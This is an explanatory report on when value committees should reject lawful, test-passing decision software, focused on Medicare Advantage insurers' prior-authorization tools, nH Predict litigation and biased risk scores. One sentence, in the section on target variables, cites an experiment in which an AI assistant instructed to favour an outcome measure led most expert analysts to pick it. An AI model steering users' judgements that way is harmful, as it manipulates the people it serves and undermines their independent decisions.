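# When a value committee should overrule a passing technical assessment: insurers' denial algorithms and risk scores

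## What a technical assessment checks and what a value committee decides

In the United States, health insurers, hospitals, welfare offices and courts use software to help decide whose treatment to cover, whose benefits to re-check and whom to jail before trial. Before an organization uses such a system, it can run a technical assessment, a set of measured tests and documented checks that the system must pass on matters such as accuracy, security and legal compliance. Each requirement that the organization fixes in advance, whether a number or a yes-or-no condition, is a formal threshold. A value committee judges whether anyone ought to use the system at all, whatever its test results. The difficult case is a system that meets every threshold but that the committee still has reason to refuse.

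Suppose a health plan handles 1,000 requests a month to cover a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after leaving hospital. A vendor offers the plan a tool that reads each request and recommends approval or denial, and a doctor on the plan's staff signs every denial. On past requests the tool agreed with the plan's own reviewers 95% of the time, meeting the plan's target. Its errors were spread about evenly across the groups the plan compared, and neither the security team nor the lawyers objected. One member of the plan's value committee says the plan should still not use the tool, because the people denied coverage would mostly be old and just out of hospital, and few of them would appeal, so its mistakes would fall on the patients least able to get them reversed.

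The plan is fictional, but its numbers follow a real count. The US health department's inspector general examined 19 insurers in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. In June 2024 these insurers denied 12% of requests for nursing-facility admission. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. (This 95% is unrelated to the tool's 95% agreement score.) For 1,000 requests, that gives 120 denials, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals, leaving about 98 denials that nobody contests. An insurer's overturn rate is the share of appealed denials it reverses, not the share of all denials that were wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and a reversal can also mean that the first request lacked a document, as the health policy research organization KFF pointed out in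 *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The overturn rate is therefore a reason to worry about the 98 uncontested denials, but not proof that they were wrong.

### The insurance decisions and the scores

Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to cover people in Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled Americans. *Medicare Advantage in 2026* (Freed, Biniek and colleagues, 2026) counts 35 million people in such plans, 55% of those eligible. Two companies, UnitedHealth Group and Humana, cover nearly half of those enrolled. Medicare pays a plan a set amount for each member, and the plan keeps what it does not spend on care, so it has a reason to refuse both unnecessary and necessary treatment.

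Suppose a member breaks a hip. Before she moves from the hospital to a nursing facility, someone must ask the plan to approve the stay, a requirement called prior authorization. Two weeks in, the plan may check whether she still needs to be there, which insurers call concurrent review. After she goes home, the facility sends its bill, and the plan decides whether to pay and how much. A refusal at that point is a claim denial. Utilization review is the general term for the insurer's judgment, at any of these stages, of whether the care is necessary and covered, although KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) warns that state and federal definitions differ.

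Insurers defend prior authorization as a way to cut low-value care and hold down costs. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of that year's denials.

Some of the software in this process only compares a patient's records with the plan's written coverage criteria. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which writes voluntary standards for health AI, calls this criteria matching and says such a tool may not deny a request automatically. Other software makes predictions, such as how many days a patient will need in a facility. These predictions resemble risk scores, which rank people by their predicted chance of an outcome. Hospitals use risk scores to pick patients for extra care, child-welfare agencies use them to screen calls about neglect, and courts use them to estimate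 whether a defendant will reoffend.

### What each check answers

Accuracy, which usually gets the most attention, is how often the system's output matches an answer that somebody has already declared correct. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) describes a vendor's fairly careful assessment of its own product. Anterior's software either recommends approving a request or passes it to a person. It never recommends a denial, an arrangement called approve-only use. The company compared the software's output with the decisions of trained nurses on 7,166 real cases under 27 coverage guidelines. It counted any disagreement as an error, whether the software had approved too readily or escalated needlessly, and found an error rate of about 6%.

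An agreement rate needs a baseline. Reviewers at the hypothetical plan approve 880 of every 1,000 requests, so a program that approved everything would agree with them 88% of the time. A program that meets the 95% target could still disagree with them on 50 requests a month, and all 50 could be extra denials.

Calibration matters for systems that output a probability. If a system is calibrated, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk will have the outcome, so a user can read the number as the actual risk. Anterior's software doesn't output probabilities, and Selvaraj and colleagues marked calibration as not applicable.

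Group comparisons show whether the system errs more often for some people than for others. Selvaraj and colleagues compared error rates rather than approval rates, because medical need differs between, say, older and younger patients. They set a tolerance of 5 percentage points either way before running the comparison, then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the gap between two groups, meaning the range of gaps that the data leave plausible. If the whole interval lay inside the tolerance, they treated the gap as negligible. If it straddled the edge, they called the result inconclusive. The gaps for sex, age and a rough measure of income were negligible by this test. Only 920 records documented race, and after adjustment for the guideline and the patient's sex, the interval ran from 4.7 points in one direction to 5.5 in the other. The company correctly reported the result for race as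 inconclusive, which leaves whoever approves the system to decide what to do about a question the data could not settle.

Security and reliability checks test whether outsiders can access patients' records and whether the system stays up. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, a list of tests and pass marks for criteria-matching tools, gives vendors a goal of 99.9% uptime, or less than nine hours of outage a year. Privacy is harder to quantify. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to insurers and hospitals but, as KFF explains, not to every technology company that handles the data.

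Legal review establishes whether the plan may use the system as it proposes. For Medicare Advantage, the main text is a February 2024 memo from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. The memo, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*, allows software to assist with a coverage decision but requires the decision to rest on the individual patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A plan may predict a patient's length of stay, but it may not end her coverage based on that prediction and must reassess her condition first. States add their own rules. Illinois, for example, lets only a clinical peer deny care as medically unnecessary.

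The last check is human sign-off, which identifies who answers for each denial. An assessor can confirm that a licensed clinician signed, as the law requires for many plans, but a signature doesn't show that the clinician thought about the case. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, worry that when software assembles the evidence and writes the summary, the reviewer starts with a preconceived answer. They also report that a significant share of insurers neither document how accurate their models are nor test them for bias. A tool that passes all six checks has therefore had more scrutiny than many tools now in use.

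### What people decide before the testing starts

Each of these checks depends on earlier decisions. The largest is the choice of target variable, the outcome that a model learns to predict. The target is often a stand-in, because no database records health need or criminal behavior directly. Courts' risk scores, for example, use re-arrest as a proxy for re-offending, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out can mislead anyone judging how well the scores predict new crime. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used health care algorithm that predicted spending as a proxy for need. Its scores appeared well calibrated by race for spending, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. More testing against spending would not have exposed the problem, since the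 model predicted spending well.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in health care and education, most of whom described making do with the data they had when choosing a target for a model to predict. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. That proved hard to predict, so the data scientist switched to kidney function, which was closer to the measurements already on file. The model was meant to demonstrate a method, and the interviewee said a clinical tool would need more care. The example shows how a model can perform well because someone changed what it predicts, though 15 interviews cannot show how common such changes are.

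Past decisions can also distort the data a model learns from. A child-welfare agency wants to know how likely a child is to come to harm if the agency does nothing, but its files show what happened after caseworkers stepped in for some families and not for others. Families whom the services helped look low-risk in those files, so a model trained on everyone will tend to screen out the families who gain most from help. One remedy is to train only on cases in which the agency did not intervene, which works if the files record the factors behind the caseworkers' choices. Zhang and Coston had 11 language models write code for such predictions. Without a hint, the six older models never restricted the data this way in the child-welfare and health care tasks, and the five newer ones did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health care responses. The rate rose to 99–100% when the prompt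 spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure. Zhang and Coston also cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI assistant had been instructed to favor. A committee can therefore receive a model whose target nobody has considered carefully.

Whoever runs the assessment also chooses the reference answers that the tool is scored against. Anterior used its nurses' decisions, which Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge may be biased. Mello and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a tool learns from an insurer's past denials as if they correctly showed what care was appropriate. The invented plan runs this risk because its tool's 95% score measures agreement with reviewers whose denials the plan nearly always reverses on appeal, so every wrong denial that the tool reproduces raises its score.

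The last thing to set is the pass mark. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who would go ahead with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a standard measure of ranking, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. They noticed that their interviewees held firm on numbers like this one but were flexible about whether the model measured the right thing, probably because only the first can be expressed as a single figure. CHAI calls for a review when the reliability of a tool's positive findings differs between groups by more than 0.05, but it lists the supporting literature for that figure, and for its uptime target, as "TBD". Anterior allows a 5-point tolerance alongside an error rate of 6%, so with enough cases to narrow the interval, a system that erred on 6% of one group's requests and 10% of another's could pass. Using such numbers isn't foolish, since somebody has to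 pick one, but *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) raises the general difficulty that with a stand-in outcome, it is unclear what level of performance is acceptable.

Evidence can inform some of these choices. An analyst can rerun an evaluation under different assumptions about how the stand-in relates to the real outcome, or look for a better stand-in. But passing shows only that a model performs well enough by the target, reference answers and pass mark that people chose, not that they chose well. Even if a model estimates exactly the right thing, whether to deploy it remains an open question. Zhang and Coston treat validity as a necessary early step and say that deployment still requires weighing ethical and institutional considerations.

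### Failed tests, legal bars and values vetoes

The invented plan could reject its tool for three different reasons. If the tool had agreed with reviewers on 91% of requests, that would be a failed test, and the vendor could retrain the model and resubmit it. If the plan meant to stop paying for nursing care on the recovery date a model predicted, it would face a legal bar, because the CMS memo forbids this however accurate the prediction is, and the plan's committee cannot waive the rule. The committee member opposes a tool that met its targets and breaks no law, because of who will be harmed by its mistakes. If the committee agrees with her, it issues a values veto, which is a refusal, on grounds of purpose, burden, respect or legitimacy, of a lawful system that passed its technical assessment. From here on, this report discusses only values vetoes.

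Changes in the law can move a use from one that is prohibited to one that is left to a value committee to veto, or the reverse. Most workers with employer coverage belong to self-funded plans, which federal law generally exempts from state insurance rules, so a use that Illinois prohibits for one insurer may be open to another plan in the same city. The federal government proposed rules in 2024 on bias in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI but never finalized them. The Trump administration has since asked Congress to override many state AI laws. Where a prohibition lapses or is never adopted, the objection behind it remains, and a value committee may be the only body left to consider it.

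Existing bodies already do parts of this work under other names. Hospitals have AI governance groups, which the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and CHAI want them to staff with clinicians, IT specialists and risk managers, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings*. Research ethics boards review proposals for studies on people and can reject a scientifically sound experiment because it would place too great a burden on its subjects. Insurers have utilization management committees, which must approve a plan's internal coverage criteria before the plan applies them. Federal auditors check this under CMS's *Audit Protocol and Data Request Medicare Part C Utilization Management (UM)*. At UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, the committee that approves these criteria also has a say over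 prior authorization.

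## How payer tools for denying care passed internal review

UnitedHealthcare's committee first met in February 2021. Over the next three months it voted for two pieces of software for handling prior authorization requests, although members had heard that one had produced more denials in testing. The minutes became public through *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff collected more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. They were building a case against the insurers and chose which lines of the minutes to quote, but they also printed the companies' replies, mostly in footnotes.

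### What the committee heard in the spring of 2021

According to the first minutes, the committee's job was to ensure that the company's utilization management was "working broadly as is intended". It decided which services needed prior authorization and which the company would review during or after treatment. More than 100 outside firms that had taken on the financial risk of some members' care generally had to follow its policies.

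In March the members saw a presentation on the HCE Auto Authorization Model, named after the company's Healthcare Economics department. The model determined which requests the company would approve automatically and which it would "force pend", meaning send to clinical and nonclinical staff for review. It weighed how often UnitedHealthcare already denied the service, the potential for what the company called fraud, waste and abuse, and how much the company would save by approving the request automatically instead of paying staff to review it. The model could not deny requests itself, but it influenced which ones went to people who could, and services that reviewers had often denied would presumably keep going to reviewers.

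On April 16 the members learned about a different tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, or MAP. It points the reviewing nurse or doctor to the parts of the record that seem to matter most, but does not sort requests. According to the minutes, it was "never a valid source to justify approval or denial of a case". When members asked whether the software created a risk of bias, they were told that the reviewing clinician had to verify that "the primary evidence is acceptable". They also heard that MAP had cut review time by six to ten minutes per request. The committee voted to adopt it.

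The answer about bias doesn't really address the question. If MAP tends to highlight some kinds of evidence and miss others, a nurse can confirm that every highlighted note is genuine and still not know what the software missed. A group comparison like the one Anterior ran on its own product would have been a better reply, but the staff don't mention one.

At the same April meeting, members asked whether the auto-authorization model was already running at Optum, a sister company that sells technology services to many insurers. It was not, but early testing had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning that a higher share of requests was denied. According to the minutes, the company said the extra denials had been "validated based on finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review", so the new process had caught evidence against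 the requests that the first reviewers overlooked.

In May the committee returned to the auto-authorization model. The staff quote a concern from this meeting about the cost of "increasing manual review rates" in the division that ran Medicare Advantage plans. The committee tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether some of its rules should send more cases to people.

UnitedHealthcare's explanation may be correct. Reviewers do miss things, and some requests they had approved may have fallen outside Medicare's rules. But the quoted minutes don't include the number of extra denials, who checked them, or how. The explanation also fits MAP, which is meant to find overlooked evidence, better than it fits the auto-authorization model. As the staff describe it, that model sorts requests and does not search medical records. The staff attribute the higher denial rate to the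 auto-authorization model and add in a footnote that clinicians using the technology denied more requests, not that the model took the decision away from them. Perhaps the model did more than sort, or perhaps whoever took the minutes conflated the two tools. A committee member would have had to clear that up to know what she was voting for.

### The denials that followed

Denials of post-acute care, the care people receive after leaving a hospital, rose steeply just after the committee's decisions. The staff obtained figures for skilled nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals (which provide intensive therapy) and long-term acute care hospitals (for people who are critically ill for weeks or months).

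| UnitedHealthcare denials of prior authorization | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| All three | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

Multiplying these rates by the number of requests gives about 22,000 denials in 2019 and about 74,500 in 2022. Nursing facility denials rose from roughly 3,000 to 34,000, which is more than half of the total increase, even though nursing facilities still had the lowest denial rate of the three.

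From 2019 to 2022, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all prior authorization requests rose from 7.3% to 7.6%. If the company had promised to suspend any new tool when the overall rate rose by more than a percentage point, this increase would not have triggered a suspension, even though the company denied more than one in five post-acute requests in 2022. Post-acute requests are a small part of the total. If they made up 2% of all requests, a 14-point rise in their denial rate would add less than 0.3 points to the overall rate. Regulators could not see the rise in Medicare's data either, because Medicare collected insurers' denial figures without breaking them down by type of service.

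Insurers have a financial reason to scrutinize this kind of care. The staff calculate that in 2022 traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for an average nursing-facility stay and about $1,900 for 30 days of nursing and therapy visits at home. Private plans negotiate their own prices, but they probably still save a good deal by moving a patient from a facility to home care.

This evidence does not prove that the software caused the rise, and the staff do not claim that it does. They write that the figures are troubling whether they came from predictive technology or from human discretion. Several facts count against the software as the explanation. The post-acute denial rate was already climbing in 2020, before the committee met. The auto-authorization model sorted medical procedures, and the staff never show that it handled admissions to nursing facilities. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare was also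 moving its post-acute reviews to naviHealth, a company its parent had bought the year before, so the reviewers and their instructions changed as well. However, the staff found no sign that members had become healthier or needed less care.

Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022 without any new tool that the staff could identify. In late 2021, Humana held training sessions in which medical directors worked through two sample cases, and the correct answer in both was to deny. One presentation stressed that these hospitals were a "high cost intervention". Part of the increase was probably a return to normal after Humana relaxed some requirements during the pandemic, but the 2022 rate was also higher than the 2019 rate of 57.3%. A company can evidently increase denials by training its doctors, and a committee that examines only software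 would miss this.

### How CVS counted mistakes

CVS's papers show more clearly what an insurer measures when it tests such a tool. In November 2019 a CVS committee saw test results for a model that predicted whether the company would approve a request for inpatient care. The developers had trained it on requests from 2017 and most of 2018, then tested it on requests from late 2018 and early 2019. They tried two settings, one to "Maximize savings" and one to "Maximize auto-approvals".

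Under both settings, the model could approve requests but not deny them. A "Mistake" meant that it had approved a request that CVS personnel thought the company should have denied. The model made such mistakes 1.5% of the time under the savings setting and 2.1% under the approvals setting. Across nearly half a million requests from Medicare Advantage members, that difference cost CVS more than $8 million in care that it would otherwise not have paid for. The savings setting had a net gain of about $3.6 million, while the approvals setting had a net loss of more than $400,000. The mistake rate was 5.2% for post-acute admissions and 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2% of the Medicare Advantage division's inpatient requests, but only 2.0% of its post-acute ones.

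The test was competent for its purpose. It used later cases than the training data, compared two settings and estimated the cost of errors. But it counted only wrongful approvals as errors. If a reviewer had wrongly denied a patient whom the model would have approved, the test counted the model's approval as the mistake. Anterior at least counted needless escalations as well as wrongful approvals. CVS told the staff that it used the model only to gather and analyze data in those years, before launching it for nursing facilities in May 2023, and that it "continued to strive" to approve more cases automatically.

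CVS's business papers show its purpose more clearly than its test results do. In an October 2022 presentation, the company estimated that automating approvals of up to 174,000 inpatient reviews would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, while 225,000 denials would save $2.5 billion. According to a March 2022 agenda, it had put aside a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Another program, Post-Acute Analytics, which used AI to monitor patients in nursing facilities, came up in April 2021, when a vice president had about a week to find $19.5 million in savings for the following year. CVS listed the program's main value as "Medical Cost Savings", and within seven months it had raised its savings estimate from about $4 million a year to more than $77 million over three years.

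UnitedHealthcare considered a tool whose purpose is less clear. In December 2022 a group of employees discussed using machine learning to predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. One of them described the aim as making the right decision early, so that there would be no appeal to lose. That is a reasonable goal, but the notes of a follow-up meeting also include the question of what the company could do during its review "to change the outcome of the appeal". The Senate staff suspected that the company wanted to correct the denials people were likely to contest, not wrongful denials in general. A model that did this could be extremely accurate and still lead the company to reconsider denials mainly for patients with the energy or the relatives to complain. Nothing in the documents shows that UnitedHealthcare built it, and CVS, which had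 planned to predict appeals in 2020, never used its version.

### What nH Predict does

The best-known of these tools, nH Predict, does not appear in the passages that Senate staff quote from the committee's meetings. It came with naviHealth, which by UnitedHealth's account began handling some post-acute reviews for its Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, about 19 months before the committee existed. But the Senate staff treat 2022 as naviHealth's first full year of managing nursing-facility requests. In March 2021 a separate internal group, the Vendor Change Project, heard that the Medicare Advantage division would be moving its post-acute services to naviHealth. A committee that reviews new software one product at a time can easily miss a tool that arrives as part of a contractor's service.

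UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in the lawsuit over nH Predict, gives the fullest description of the tool from the company's side. nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients. It estimates how long she will stay in a nursing facility, how much function she will regain there, how much therapy and help at home she will need, how likely she is to return to the hospital, and where similar patients went afterward. naviHealth's care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, use these estimates to plan the patient's discharge, for example by arranging equipment at home.

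naviHealth's coordinators also use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they will check whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. On each date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, a physician who can end coverage. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators, who may approve care but not deny it, and about 122 medical directors. UnitedHealth says that the coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgment and that no medical director relies on nH Predict to deny care.

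Even if all of that is true, the prediction could still matter. If the software predicts that a patient will leave on day 17, her coordinator has a reason to open her file around then. A patient with the same condition and a longer estimate would be reviewed later. One case in the Senate documents fits this pattern. nH Predict estimated that a patient who entered a facility in June 2019 would need 16.6 days, and according to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth ended coverage on day 17. But this is a single case chosen by a lawyer, and coverage could also have ended on day 17 because the prediction was correct.

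naviHealth allegedly went further and made its staff follow the algorithm's predictions. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, repeats reporting by the health news outlet STAT that naviHealth set a target in 2023 for keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Potter is a long-standing critic of the insurers, but STAT's reporting rests on internal documents. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. No clinician could meet that target for each patient by judgment alone, although a target for the average across many patients would leave more room.

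The role of nH Predict in admissions is also disputed. According to notes in a naviHealth presentation from January 2022, a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in the hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate staff that the document was wrong if it suggested that the algorithm decided admissions. In its 2026 court filing, UnitedHealth said that coordinators had not used nH Predict in any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which suggests that some had used it before then. This doesn't contradict the earlier denial, which was only that the algorithm decided admissions, not that coordinators consulted it.

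### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, Potter writes, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They hope to represent everyone whose Medicare Advantage benefits the company denied because of nH Predict since November 2019. (Their complaint gives the tool a "90% error rate", a figure taken from appealed denials alone.)

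In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims, because federal Medicare law overrides state-law complaints about coverage decisions. The claims that survived are for breach of contract and of the duty to act in good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care, so the court will ask whether the company kept that promise, not whether the patients should have received more days of care or whether nH Predict's estimates were any good. Even if the court finds for the company because physicians made the decisions, those physicians may have deferred to the software more than a value committee would accept.

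The plaintiffs then asked for the company's internal records, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on March 9, granted much of the request. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its AI Review Board's records about nH Predict and to name the board's members. UnitedHealth had objected that breaking an internal policy is not a breach of contract, but Elkins answered that records of the company's "review and oversight of nH Predict" were directly relevant to its alleged conduct. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on the tool's development goals and expected benefits, whether the tool was meant to replace physicians, the savings in post-acute care that the company expected from buying naviHealth, and how the company judged the coordinators' performance.

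Elkins did not require the company to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it. For this lawsuit at least, the court found it more useful to know what UnitedHealth wanted from the software and who was supposed to oversee it. Elkins also accepted UnitedHealth's uncontradicted evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. Yet UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose sharply for those hospitals too. Something other than nH Predict probably caused that rise, and it may also explain part of the rise for nursing facilities.

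The records go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the public will see them only if they appear in later filings. UnitedHealth got more time to produce them because of the volume of material, some of it nearly nine years old, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In its May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of the whole class. The court expected the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

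Those dates may have moved. Over the summer UnitedHealth asked to add the filed-rate defense, under which courts do not second-guess a price that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs want compensation partly on the theory that members paid too much for insurance that did not include the human review it promised. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) they objected that UnitedHealth had known about this theory since 2023 and was raising the defense too late. On September 1 Elkins sided with the company. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) from that hearing also gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps. Georgetown Law's docket list shows UnitedHealth's amended answer on September 4 and another scheduling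 order on September 18. The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, a question Elkins left for later in the case in the March order.

### PxDx and the signature

Cigna's PxDx raises the opposite problem, because nobody doubts that doctors signed the denials. According to Potter's summary of the complaint, the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. Each denial would still have the signature that an assessor checks for.

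Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) listed the case next to the Lokken suit and a similar one against Humana in Kentucky. Cigna was still fighting the suit in late September 2026, so the one-second figure remains an allegation. It still suggests an easy check for any committee. Review software normally records when a clinician opens a file and when she signs, and the time between the two shows whether she could have read it.

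### How unusual these insurers are

UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, denied requests for care in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals at some of the highest rates in the program, according to a companion report to the inspector general's June 2026 work on nursing facilities. UnitedHealthcare denied 66% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals in June 2024, while 16 smaller insurers denied 41% on average. The inspector general could not say why some insurers' rates were so much higher than others' but raised the possibility that they were interpreting the coverage rules in their own way.

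Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, quoted these figures in a July 14 letter to UnitedHealthcare from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). They wrote that the disparities in the 2024 report had either lasted or grown worse. "Lasted" is more accurate, because UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities was 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. That difference is small, and it compares a full year with a single month. The company's denial rate for rehabilitation hospitals had fallen from 71.4%.

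The letter's figures on naviHealth are more worrying. Among people who already lived in nursing homes, naviHealth denied requests for skilled nursing care at a rate nearly 50% higher than other Medicare Advantage insurers did. It also denied these residents more than three times as often as all other members. Some of the gap could have a medical reason, since residents who return to their nursing home after a hospital stay already have staff around them. But a comparison by age, sex and income could miss this group completely, because the group is defined by where people live.

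The senators asked UnitedHealthcare to name every predictive tool it uses to evaluate care and to provide any policies adopted since October 2025 to keep such tools from unduly influencing clinicians. They also cited an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of physicians said predictive technology had increased denials or would increase them. The survey is evidence of distrust, not of how many insurers use the tools. Contracts give a better idea of how far a single tool can spread. Humana has worked with naviHealth since 2017, and Optum sells its services to many insurers, so one company's approval of a tool can affect another company's members.

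Other insurers' own reviews may not be any stricter. UnitedHealthcare's members at least asked about bias, while Mello and colleagues found that a significant share of insurers do not test their models for it. Humana had a written standard on the ethical use of "augmented intelligence", a term it preferred because it wanted people to make the decisions. The standard noted that some contractors might use "Artificial Intelligence". The Senate staff took the change of wording as a sign that contractors had more freedom to leave people out, but one adjective is weak evidence for that, especially since the standard also applied to contractors "where applicable". The wording does leave open who at Humana would check a contractor's tool.

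### What a committee charged with values could have asked

UnitedHealthcare's committee was responsible for making sure that prior authorization worked as intended, and its questions were sensible for that job. A value committee would have started with the extra denials. It could have asked clinicians to judge a sample of the denied requests against Medicare's coverage rules, without knowing what the software had flagged. It could also have asked for the approvals that the new process had produced. If the software was finding overlooked evidence, some of that evidence should have supported paying for care. If the software found only reasons to refuse, the committee would have needed to know what the developers had designed it to look for.

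The committee could also have asked for denial rates by type of care. UnitedHealthcare later gave the Senate those figures, so the records existed. In the spring of 2021 they would have shown that the denial rate for nursing facilities had nearly tripled in a year, from 1.4% to 4.1%. The rate was still low, and there may have been an innocent explanation, since some admission rules were relaxed during the pandemic. But it would have been worth asking for one before approving a tool that had increased denials in testing.

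Patients' outcomes after a denial are the most important thing to find out and the hardest. In 2022 UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many requests for home health care as in 2021. The company attributed the growth to new authorization requirements, an expansion of its home care business and patients' preferences. The Senate staff could not tell how many of those patients had first asked for a nursing facility and been turned down. UnitedHealthcare could have matched the two sets of requests in its own files and tracked which patients went back to the hospital or died.

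The results might have favored the company. Some studies, mostly of data from 2018 or earlier, found that Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, including returning to the hospital less often. If denied patients had recovered just as well at home, the case against the tools would be much weaker. The remaining objections would be that families have to fight for care that Medicare covers and that the savings come mainly from people who don't appeal.

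A committee could also have asked about the company itself, including how UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth evaluated their reviewers and whether anyone's bonus or job depended on staying close to a predicted number of days. UnitedHealth has offered to show in the Lokken case that it does not pay medical directors according to how many requests they deny, and the coordinators' targets are among the records that Elkins ordered it to produce. The committee could have obtained both from the personnel department in 2021. It could also have asked for the business case, which is where CVS wrote down the purpose.

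Since 2025 the utilization management committees of Medicare Advantage insurers have had to publish a yearly analysis of how prior authorization affects members with low incomes or disabilities. The analysis requires only overall percentages, not a breakdown by type of care, so an insurer can comply in full and still give its committee the kind of overall figure that barely moved between 2019 and 2022. The Senate staff wanted CMS to require the committees to write rules that keep predictions from swaying reviewers. CMS had already declined to make insurers report which software they used in a decision, because it judged that the information was not worth the effort of collecting.

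## Risk scores that passed their tests and were still contested

Hardly anyone outside UnitedHealth has been able to test nH Predict on real patients, so the argument about it relies on memos, minutes and court filings. Researchers and reporters have had better access to some of the risk scores that hospitals, welfare offices and courts use. They could compare the scores with later outcomes, and Amsterdam handed over the model itself. This access lets outsiders examine whether objectors had noticed something the tests missed or would have objected whatever the tests found.

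### An accurate prediction of the wrong outcome

Many US hospitals run care-management programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing attention and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to help choose patients. Zhang and Coston's example of a bad proxy in health care is one such algorithm. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its use at a large academic hospital, and reporters soon identified it as a product of Optum, UnitedHealthcare's sister company. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not her race, to predict what her care would cost in the next. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the program automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile.

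The score was calibrated for cost among both Black and white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a reliable measure and passed the model.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they also had the hospital's records of how ill the patients were. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients and counted each person's chronic conditions. At the cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients' high blood pressure and diabetes were also less well controlled at the same score. The difference in group size didn't worry Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who was not involved in the study, who told Scientific American in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*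 that it reflected the data that exist.

The disparity arose because Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of equally sick white patients. Their care cost less because they had more trouble getting it and because doctors treated them differently once they did. The model learned this difference correctly, so it ranked a Black patient below a white patient who was no sicker but whose care had cost more.

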